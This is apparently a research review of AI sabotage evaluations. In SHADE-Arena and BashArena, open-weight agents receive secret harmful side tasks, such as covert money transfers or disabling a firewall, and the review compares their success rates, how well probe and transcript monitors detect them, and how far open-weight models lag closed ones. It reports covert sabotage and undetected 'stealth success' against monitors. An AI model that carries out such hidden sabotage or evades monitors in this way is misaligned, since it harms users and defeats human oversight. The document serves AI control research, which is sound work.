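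The rates for Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model, rest on about half the planned runs. It overran its context window in 175 honest runs and 187 attack runs, even after repeated attempts, and Hollinsworth and colleagues dropped those runs instead of counting them as failures. The remaining runs are presumably the ones that went better. Counting the overruns as failures would leave the model's main-task rate at zero and lower its side-task rate from 5.6% to about 3%. The rates for the other models would barely change, because the four larger Qwen models overran in only eight runs in total and Kimi K3 never did.

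The same graders marked every model, so the models can be compared with one another, but the same grading mistakes could affect all the rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a defective scorer in a sixteenth scenario and removed that scenario for every model. If any of the remaining main-task checks are stricter than a real user would be, all six models are better at the work than the table suggests.

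### Harm without the work

Except for the smallest model, models that failed most of their main tasks could still complete the harmful side tasks. In attack runs, Qwen3.5-9B passed 2.4% of main tasks and completed 53% of side tasks, while Qwen3.5-397B passed a tenth of main tasks and completed three quarters of side tasks.

The published rates don't show how often both happened in the same run, but the bounds from the previous section limit how often they could have. The table below applies those bounds to the 15-scenario results.

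| Model | Both tasks done | Side task done, main task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 to 2.4% | 50.6 to 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 to 9.5% | 55.9 to 65.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0 to 6.1% | 62.4 to 68.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 to 9.9% | 65.4 to 75.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 to 24.5% | 42.5 to 67.0% |

These ranges are slightly approximate, because a few runs had a usable grade for one task and not the other. The middle column is also a ceiling on joint success, since a monitor would catch some of the runs in which the agent did both. (That 42.5% appears both here and as Kimi K3's honest pass rate is a coincidence.)

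At least 87% of Qwen3.5-397B's successful sabotage, and at least 63% of Kimi K3's, happened in runs where the model failed the main task. Qwen3.5-397B succeeded at sabotage in at least 73% of the runs where it failed the main task, only slightly below its overall rate. A test that reported only runs where the agent succeeded at both the main task and the sabotage would therefore miss most of these agents' successful sabotage.

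Kimi K3 may well look like the more dangerous agent on joint success, since its rate could be as high as 24.5%, while Qwen3.5-397B's can't exceed 9.9%. On side tasks alone, Qwen3.5-397B is ahead by 8.3 points, about two and a half standard errors.

Kimi K3 seems to have done less harm mainly because it started the side task less often. On the 14 scenarios used for the detector tests (the ten above and four that Anthropic has never named publicly), a labelling model marked the first step toward the side task in each attack run. It found such a step in 349 of Qwen3.5-397B's 350 attack runs, and the agent completed the side task in 289. For Kimi K3, it found such a step in 307 runs, and the agent completed the side task in 274. Twenty of those 274 had no marked start, all in a scenario about dividing money between charities, where the labelling rule left many of the relevant steps undecided.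 If those 20 count as starts, Kimi K3 completed about 84% of the side tasks it started and Qwen3.5-397B about 83%. It is unclear from the counts why Kimi K3 sometimes never started. It could have declined, overlooked the instruction or spent the run on the main task, and each explanation would have different implications for a frontier agent.

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, usually failed at both the main task and the side task. It started the side task in 66 of the 206 attack runs that stayed within its context window, and completed it in 12 of the 202 that the graders could mark. Moving from 2 to 9 billion parameters raised the side-task rate by 47 percentage points but the honest main-task rate by less than five. So an agent can be too weak to sabotage reliably in these scenarios, but it can gain that ability long before it becomes useful for the main task.

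Part of the reason is probably that the side tasks are smaller. In Anthropic's bank example, one missed payment fails the main task, while the side task is a single transfer. Anthropic listed skipping parts of the task as a common failure in 2025, which fits this pattern. It also listed misunderstanding the side task and falsely claiming to have attempted it. Qwen3.5-397B completed three quarters of its side tasks, so those two failures can't have been very common for that model.

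Adding a secret side task also made the agents worse at the main task. Kimi K3 lost 18 percentage points, or 42% of its passes, and Qwen3.5-397B lost 5.3 points, or 35%. The proportional losses are similar, but Kimi K3's drop is more than five times its standard error, while Qwen3.5-397B's is only about twice. Qwen3.5-27B's drop is roughly equal to its standard error, so results from that model alone could not show whether a side task lowers main-task success.

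### Pass rates in BashArena

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran only Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3 on BashArena, because smaller models did too poorly there to give meaningful results. The rates that follow therefore describe only the largest model in each family.

Each agent attempted 628 of the 637 tasks five times, once honestly and once with each of four side tasks. The other nine had graders that hung or containers that would not start. These tasks cover a much wider range of work than SHADE-Arena's 15 or so scenarios, but with only one run per task and condition, the results are weak evidence about any single task.

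The agents' measured success depends heavily on the scoring method. On BashArena, Qwen3.5-397B passed an average of 56% to 64% of test cases, depending on the condition, and Kimi K3 averaged 74% in honest runs. But of the 3,108 runs that Qwen3.5-397B finished within the original time limit, only 134 (4.3%) passed every test. Judged by how often it left a fully working system, Qwen3.5-397B did worse on BashArena than on SHADE-Arena.

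The harm rates were high for all three agents:

| Agent | Side-task success, range over the four side tasks | Side-task success, all attack runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81 to 92% | 89% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66 to 83% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 85 to 98% | 91% |

If success at the main task means passing every test, Qwen3.5-397B achieved both the main task and the harmful goal in at most about 5% of its attack runs. It passed every test in 134 runs, which would be about 5% of its attack runs even if all 134 were attack runs. It achieved the harmful goal in 89% of its attack runs.

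The side task reduced main-task performance less in BashArena than in SHADE-Arena. Most of the attack scores were within about three points of the honest ones. Kimi K3 had the clearest loss, falling from 74.3% to about 70% under three of the four side tasks. In SHADE-Arena it lost 42% of its passes. The scoring probably accounts for some of the difference, since an agent that breaks one component fails a few tests out of many in BashArena but loses the whole pass in SHADE-Arena. The tasks also differ, and the two effects can't be separated with these data.

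The grading complicates the comparison between main-task and side-task success. All three agents got their best main-task scores when the side task was to disable the firewall. Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra scored four to six points higher in those runs than in honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the firewall was blocking some of the main-task tests. If so, the higher scores don't mean that the agents did the main task better.

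The other concerns the side-task graders, which inspect only the state of the system at the end of the run. For two of the four side tasks, an agent could satisfy the grader by a route other than the one it chose, perhaps even by mistake. A clumsy agent might do this more often than a careful one. Applying the same graders to honest runs would show how often they report harm that nobody asked for, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not do this. Accidents can't be the main explanation for success rates of 66% and above, but they could account for a few percentage points of the difference between agents.

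### Detector scores

The probes did far worse and were less consistent on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on any of the larger ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three wordings of the question they asked an agent before reading its internal states. Changing the wording shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, which is most of the range between chance and a perfect score, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen models from 9B upwards.

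Even Qwen3.5-2B supplied 1,053 steps that came after the start of a side task, so a shortage of attacks doesn't explain the low scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a probe can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. A very small model may not keep track of whether it has done something the user didn't ask for. Its behaviour may also be too disordered to read. The scores change sharply between 2B and 9B, where side-task success also jumps but main-task success hardly moves, so a low main-task pass rate doesn't by itself mean that probes will fail. That observation comes from one family of models, since Nemotron has no SHADE-Arena outcomes to compare with its detector scores.

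On the larger models, the four probe designs scored within 0.05 of each other for every agent except Kimi K3. On Kimi K3, the two designs that read many positions in the text scored 0.98, while the two that read a single position scored 0.94 and 0.89. The gap was wider on BashArena, where the first two designs scored 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the question, and the other two scored 0.73 to 0.85.

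The probes differed most on Kimi K3, which was also the most successful agent at its main tasks. Kimi K3 also differs from the other agents in developer and design, so this result doesn't establish that more capable agents are harder to read with simple probes. Tuning may also explain part of the gap between the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and for one of the two weaker probe designs, those settings ranked only sixth of 32 on Kimi K3. For the weakest design, they were the best of the settings tried, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation there.

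Monitors that read only the transcript had a different advantage with the weaker agents, which often announced what they were doing. Hollinsworth and colleagues searched the agents' visible text and commands in BashArena for phrases such as "side task" and "red team". Depending on the side task, at least one such phrase appeared in 125 to 423 of Qwen3.5-397B's 628 attack runs, in 203 to 389 of Nemotron-3 Ultra's, and in only 8 to 24 of Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 wrote a short message in 73% of its steps, while Nemotron-3 Ultra wrote none in 95% of its steps, so Kimi K3's lower count isn't simply the result of writing fewer messages. A text monitor's detection rate on Qwen3.5-397B therefore partly measures how often that agent reveals what it is doing, and could poorly predict the monitor's detection rate on an agent that rarely does so.

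Honest runs can also look harmful. The labelling model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged every step of the honest BashArena runs against each of the four side tasks:

| Honest BashArena runs | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one step labelled harmful | 23.8% | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| Judgements that a step was harmful | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| Average steps per run | 78 | 101 | 49 |
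| Runs that touched any of 12 sensitive files | 14% | 22% | 47% |

The differences in the first row partly reflect the length of the runs, since a longer run has more chances to contain a suspicious step. The row is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a struggling agent's honest work looks more like sabotage. Per judgement, Nemotron-3 Ultra has the lowest rate of the three models. Qwen3.5-397B's rate per judgement is about twice Kimi K3's, while their rates per run differ by a factor of more than three.

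Almost all of these labels also come from a single rule, the one for disabling the firewall. In 610 of the 628 tasks, the agent has to change the firewall's settings to reach a database it needs for the work, and the rule does not cover some legitimate ways to do this. Two other judges mostly agreed with the harmful labels when they reread a sample, so the rule is a more likely cause than random error by the labelling model. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues did not have a stronger model settle those cases. The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern from the first. Kimi K3, the agent with the fewest harmful labels, touched sensitive files in nearly half its honest runs, so whether weak agents' honest work looks more suspicious depends on what the monitor treats as suspicious.

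These labels do not count against the detectors directly, because Hollinsworth and colleagues treat every step of an honest run as innocent, regardless of its label. On SHADE-Arena, the labelling model labelled a step harmful in a much smaller share of honest runs: 4.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, 2.6% for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 1.1% for Kimi K3. The order of Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 matches their honest pass rates, but two agents are too few to establish a relationship.

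### Closed models

Hollinsworth and colleagues used closed models as monitors and judges but never as agents, so their results don't show how far Kimi K3's 42.5% is below what a frontier agent would score on the same scenarios. Anthropic runs SHADE-Arena on its new models and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. Three of the 2026 cards don't show the size of the gap either, because they report how often the agent completed the side task without being caught, but not how often it finished the main task in honest runs.

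The headline measure has also changed since 2025, from joint success to a "stealth success rate", which counts every run where the agent completes the side task undetected. Anthropic still tells the agent to do both tasks, but an agent could score well without doing the main task, so these rates aren't comparable with the 2025 figures and don't show how well models perform the main task.

Anthropic's published stealth rates are hard to compare even with one another. In April, with the agent's reasoning visible to the monitor, Anthropic put the stealth rate of Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 4 to 5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives about the same rate for that model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave a rate of 16 to 17% for both the new model and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's rate had more than tripled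 in five months, during which Anthropic had changed the monitor and begun searching automatically for the instructions that made each attacker stealthiest.

The September card also covers LinuxArena, where Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half its attempts when it worked without extended thinking and was told to write only one short sentence per turn. Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 managed 89% and 91% in BashArena. This difference doesn't show that the open-weight agents are more capable saboteurs, because the tasks differ and the open-weight agents weren't restricted in this way.

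Anthropic has at least some of the runs needed for a proper comparison. The April card mentions runs with only the main task, on which the monitor's false-positive rate was about 2%. Grading the work in those runs would give a closed model's honest pass rate to compare with Kimi K3's, if both used the same scenarios.

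## How far open-weight models trail closed ones on general agent work

Researchers have no closed model's honest pass rate to compare with Kimi K3's, so they have to use general benchmark scores to judge how far a stand-in trails a frontier agent. They usually express the gap in months. Estimates made in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, mostly because they use different benchmarks. Nearly all of them describe the largest open-weight models, which few safety researchers can afford to retrain.

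### How a lag in months is calculated

The basic way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one index score per model. In May 2026, it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight index points.

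For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score by November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

That figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the low end more than eight months before Kimi K2.6 came out, and the high end is about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The true uncertainty is probably smaller. Most recent models have intervals that extend about eight points above the estimate and three below, so much of the error seems to be in the scale itself and would move open and closed models together.

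Index points also don't convert neatly into months. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month and eight-point figures are separate averages and needn't match exactly, but a twofold difference is large enough to make four months look low even on this index.

Another method measures the lag on each benchmark separately. The analyst sets score thresholds, for example at every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Across 17 benchmarks, this gave a lag in mid-2026 of roughly 8 to 10 months where the questions were private and 4 to 6 months where they were public. The method slightly favours whichever side gets tested more, usually closed models, because the first model to pass a threshold has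 often had some luck.

Both methods measure how long an open-weight model took to reach a level that closed models had already reached. They can't measure how long it will take to reach the level of today's best closed model. They also usually count from a closed model's public release, so they understate the lag behind models that companies run internally. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so any lag measured against o3 is four months longer if counted from the announcement.

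### Why the estimates differ

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Since the model is the same, the six-month difference comes from the choice of tests and how they were run.

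There is good reason to prefer the eight-month figure. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that developers could not have trained on, while DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. Faulty hosting probably doesn't explain the lower scores, since CAISI ran the model on hardware it rented and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results.

Two months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, about six months older, and its cyber ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, about four months older. Its software results are the most relevant to sabotage tests, because the models work there as agents with tools:

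| Model | PortBench (private) | SWE-bench Verified (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 80.1 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 60.7 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 43.8 | 73.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 41.7 | 75.3 |

The better of the two open-weight models is 36 points behind the best closed model on PortBench, where an agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is scored on the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. The gap is 14 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from public software projects. On the three mathematics tests in the same assessment, GLM-5.2 is within about two points of the best score.

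The PortBench result may be partly due to open-weight developers training on public benchmarks. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, has similar scores, with 41% on PortBench and 73% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's earlier evaluation. Claude Opus 4.8 also beats GPT-5.5 on the public test but loses to it by 17 points on the private one. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong agents from average ones.

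An older evaluation, CAISI (2025), also found a larger gap on agent work than on general knowledge. Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model in November 2025, scored within a point of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents, it scored 56.2%, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Opus 4, a model released more than five months before it. An average over all subjects would therefore understate how far Kimi K2 Thinking trailed as an agent.

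Later estimates of the lag in particular skills also exceed four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a September 2026 estimate of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber ability. The best open-weight model in the October comparison was GLM-5.3.

The main estimate on the other side comes from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, the AI evaluator, and in September 2026 estimated a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief acknowledged that the report was partly advocacy. The data are a bigger problem. The update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026, but its last open-weight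 model is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. Unless Mozilla had newer measurements, its September figure for open-weight models is an extrapolation.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average over general benchmarks | About 3 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
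| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average over general benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Trends fitted to METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

For agent work, six to eight months seems a better working estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models than four. Results from the independent tests with private tasks mostly fall in or near that range, while the shorter estimates rely on public benchmarks, developers' own scores or extrapolation.

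There is less evidence on Kimi K3, the strongest stand-in in the previous section. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot reports that it beats Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35, as summarised in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, looked only at cyber ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the latest frontier models. They describe these results as preliminary, and the overall cyber rating rests on one benchmark.

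### The models researchers can afford to retrain

All of those lags are between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. Many safety experiments need a model that the researcher can retrain, which is usually much smaller than the best open-weight model. A figure like "four months behind" therefore doesn't apply to an experiment on a 30-billion-parameter model.

Mozilla found that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, but the gap was larger for models that run on less hardware. The best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points behind. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerator chips for serving it, although the developers of the vLLM serving software give a minimum of eight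 very large ones. Retraining all of a model's parameters takes several times more memory than running it.

CAISI's results from late 2025 show a similar pattern on agent work. On SWE-bench Verified, the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 10 points below the closed Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 42.6%, nearly 14 points below Kimi K2 Thinking. That gap is larger than the one between Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.

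Smaller models don't always do much worse. In Epoch AI's index, the hosted version of the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scores 146.1 and that of the model with 35 billion scores 144.9, a difference well within the error. This fits the SHADE-Arena results, where Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-397B had similar honest pass rates. Within one developer's family, moving to a smaller model may reduce performance only slightly on some tasks, and the larger loss comes from not using the best open-weight model available.

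An open-weight model used as a stand-in for a closed one falls further behind as closed models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less. The larger gpt-oss model, which came out that month, scores 140.8, roughly the same as o3-mini from January 2025. A researcher still using it in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 came out, was working with a model about 15 months behind the frontier. Experiments, write-up and review can easily add another half-year before publication.

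### Why a few months can mean a large gap on long tasks

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled people to do each task, records how long they take, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR (2026) warns that the horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually much faster than people.

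By May 2026, METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were too short, and it then built harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that pace, even a lag of a few months makes a large difference. When the frontier horizon is 27 hours, a model four months behind would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours, which is 2.2 times shorter. A model eight months behind would have a horizon of just under six hours, which is 4.7 times shorter.

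A simple model shows how this could affect a sabotage test. Suppose an agent has to get every step right and has the same chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each one. If it gets a step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Halving the mistake rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can manage half the time. If that alone explained METR's trend, a model four months behind would make mistakes 2.2 times as often as the frontier model, and one eight months behind 4.7 times as often. Suppose the frontier agent fails at 1% of steps:

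| Agent | Success per step | Success over 25 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 99.0% | 78% | 61% |
| Four months behind | 97.8% | 58% | 34% |
| Eight months behind | 95.3% | 30% | 9% |

On single steps, the agent eight months behind is less than four percentage points worse than the frontier agent, a gap that might barely show up on a benchmark of short questions. Over 25 steps, which Anthropic gives as the average for a SHADE-Arena task, it is 48 points worse. Over 50 steps, it succeeds less than a sixth as often as the frontier agent.

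A constant risk of failure throughout a task explains at most part of how real agents fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk were constant, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, giving 21%. Agents can often notice and fix a mistake, and tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

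The constant-risk model therefore probably exaggerates how much the gap grows with length. One pair of models from November 2025 gives an idea of the real pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50% horizon of just under an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from eight months earlier. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about five times as long, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20. But the two models were much closer on tasks short enough to do reliably. At 80% success, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 27 minutes, compared with about 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

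CAISI's method of combining benchmarks produces a similar effect without any assumption about steps. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on any given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro should therefore succeed 88% of the time on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, 39% where GPT-5.5 succeeds 90% of the time, and about 7% where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time. The same difference in ability lowers the success rate much more on tasks that the stronger model can only just do than on easy ones. AISI's advice to choose main tasks that weaker models do much worse on pushes sabotage tests toward these harder tasks.

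Benchmark horizons may also overstate frontier agents' abilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they do so greatly for real research work, and OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours is far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly graded by a program, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. SHADE-Arena and BashArena tasks are also self-contained and mostly graded automatically, so METR's figures are probably a better guide to them than to office work. Even if every horizon is too long, open-weight agents could still be just as far behind.

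### From general benchmarks to sabotage tests

These estimates are too loose to predict how a frontier agent would do on the main tasks of a sabotage test. Suppose some closed agent is as far ahead of Kimi K3 as GPT-5.5 was ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were 1.5 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 times on PortBench. Applying those odds ratios to Kimi K3's 42.5% pass rate on honest SHADE-Arena runs gives the closed agent a pass rate of 53% or 77%. Neither benchmark involves email or bank accounts, so there is little reason to prefer either figure, and the true rate, which would also depend on the harness, could easily be outside that range.

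General benchmarks also give an agent one job at a time, but Kimi K3 did much worse at its main tasks when it also had a side task. A more capable agent's main-task performance might drop less, because it has ability to spare, or the agent might put more effort into the side task. We can't tell which would happen from how many months open-weight models trail closed ones.

The lag can overstate how far a stand-in trails the frontier on side tasks. Qwen3.5-397B scores slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index, which put it at least ten months behind the frontier when it came out. Yet it completed three quarters of its side tasks in SHADE-Arena, so even a perfect agent could complete only a third more. Its honest main-task rate was only 15.2%, so a better agent could pass more than six times as many main tasks.

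None of these benchmarks measures how well an agent hides what it is doing, and detection rates depend heavily on that ability. In BashArena, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 completed almost the same share of side tasks, but Qwen3.5-397B announced its sabotage far more often. A general capability score would have been little help in predicting that difference.

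## Why open-weight agents fail: changed set-ups and transcript studies

Kimi K3 passed 42.5% of its main tasks in honest SHADE-Arena runs, but the harness, the wording of the task, the server that hosts the model and the grader also affect that score. A researcher who fixed a fault in one of these could get a stronger stand-in without changing the model.

The most direct way to test whether the set-up causes these failures is to change it while keeping the same model. Researchers published many such experiments in 2026, mostly on programming and office work, though none of those described below used SHADE-Arena or BashArena. Moving a model from one well-built harness to another usually changed its pass rate by a few points, but a harness that suited the model badly could cut the rate by half or more. On the hardest tasks, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones even in the harness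 that suited them best.

### Changing the harness but not the model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. TUA-Bench covers general work in a terminal, ALE-CLI covers professional workflows, and Terminal-Bench 4 covers hard command-line tasks. The researchers also ran the two closed models in their developers' own harnesses, for a total of 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table shows each model's score in its worst and best harness.

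| Model | TUA-Bench (120 tasks) | ALE-CLI (99 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 4 (63 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 58.2 to 68.9 | 43.5 to 54.3 | 30.2 to 57.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 61.0 to 66.4 | 49.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 60.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 53.6 to 63.0 | 46.1 to 51.7 | 31.7 to 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 50.5 to 64.4 | 39.2 to 54.9 | 11.1 to 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 51.9 to 62.6 | 40.9 to 51.2 | 3.2 to 9.5 |

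The best harness changed from one benchmark to another for every model except Kimi K3, which always did best in openJiuwen. The models' rankings also depended on the harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but lost to it by 30 points in Pi, a much sparser harness. An open-weight model could even overtake a closed one. Claude Opus 5 passed 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands and the open-weight GLM-5.3 passed 26, but in DeepSeek's harness Claude passed 22 and GLM-5.3 passed 27.

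Comparing each model's best score gives a rough idea of how much the harness can explain. On TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, the best open-weight model comes within five points of the best closed one, but on Terminal-Bench 4, GLM-5.3 trails GPT-6 Astra by 17 points and Kimi K3 trails it by 32. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so a Terminal-Bench 4 score can have a standard error of about six points, and the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. Neither problem is large enough to explain a 32-point gap.

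Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran every task four times, which makes their rankings more reliable. They tested four models from Chinese developers in four harnesses on up to six benchmarks, and with some extra conditions they collected 52,168 runs. On 45 bug-fixing tasks, the average pass rates were:

| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Pi | DeepAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
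| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 10.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 26.7% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% |

MiniMax M3 passes almost twice as many tasks as DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode but fewer in Codex CLI. Kimi K2.7 goes from second place in OpenCode to last in Codex CLI. But on a benchmark of long-context planning, every model scored higher in Codex CLI than in the other three harnesses, and Kimi K2.7 scored 54% there compared with 28% in OpenCode.

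Kimi K2.7's widest gap between harnesses was on ClawMark, a benchmark of office-style workflows that span several simulated days. The model scored 70.4 in OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex CLI. Crash counts would not have revealed the problem, because every Codex CLI run ended normally and left output the grader could read, while only 88% of the OpenCode runs did. Zhang and colleagues looked for runs in which the model said in its reasoning that it would take an action and then didn't take it. They found some in Codex CLI and many in Pi, where Kimi K2.7 also scored about 12. Those runs scored barely a point lower than the others in the same harness, so the missing actions can't explain most of the gap.

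Harness changes may also affect scores that are closer to safety. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules. A small Qwen model was the most compliant of the four (93.6%) in a harness with a reviewer and the least compliant (82.1%) when it had to search for the policy. The error ranges of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranks mean little, but the Qwen model's drop was statistically significant.

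### Why other experiments find almost no effect

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with two of the same models. Three open-weight models were run on 642 software tasks in three harnesses: Pi, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Across the harnesses, the pass rate varied by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for the third model, Inkling. Across all runs, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a task was solved, while the task explained 32%.

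Pass rates differed little between harnesses partly because these tasks were too easy for the two stronger models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 passed at least 95% of them in every harness. Kimi K3 failed about 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode, which is over 70% more failures in Pi, although the pass rates differed by less than two percentage points. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 41 in Pi and 45 in each of the other harnesses.

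Task length probably matters as well. On Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 scored 17 points lower in Pi than in its best harness, and the two studies used nearly the same version of Pi. But Dan and colleagues stopped each run after 50 minutes, while a Terminal-Bench 4 run could last eight hours. A longer run is more likely to hit a hung command or a dropped connection that ruins it.

Some of the apparent harness effects are due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26%. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

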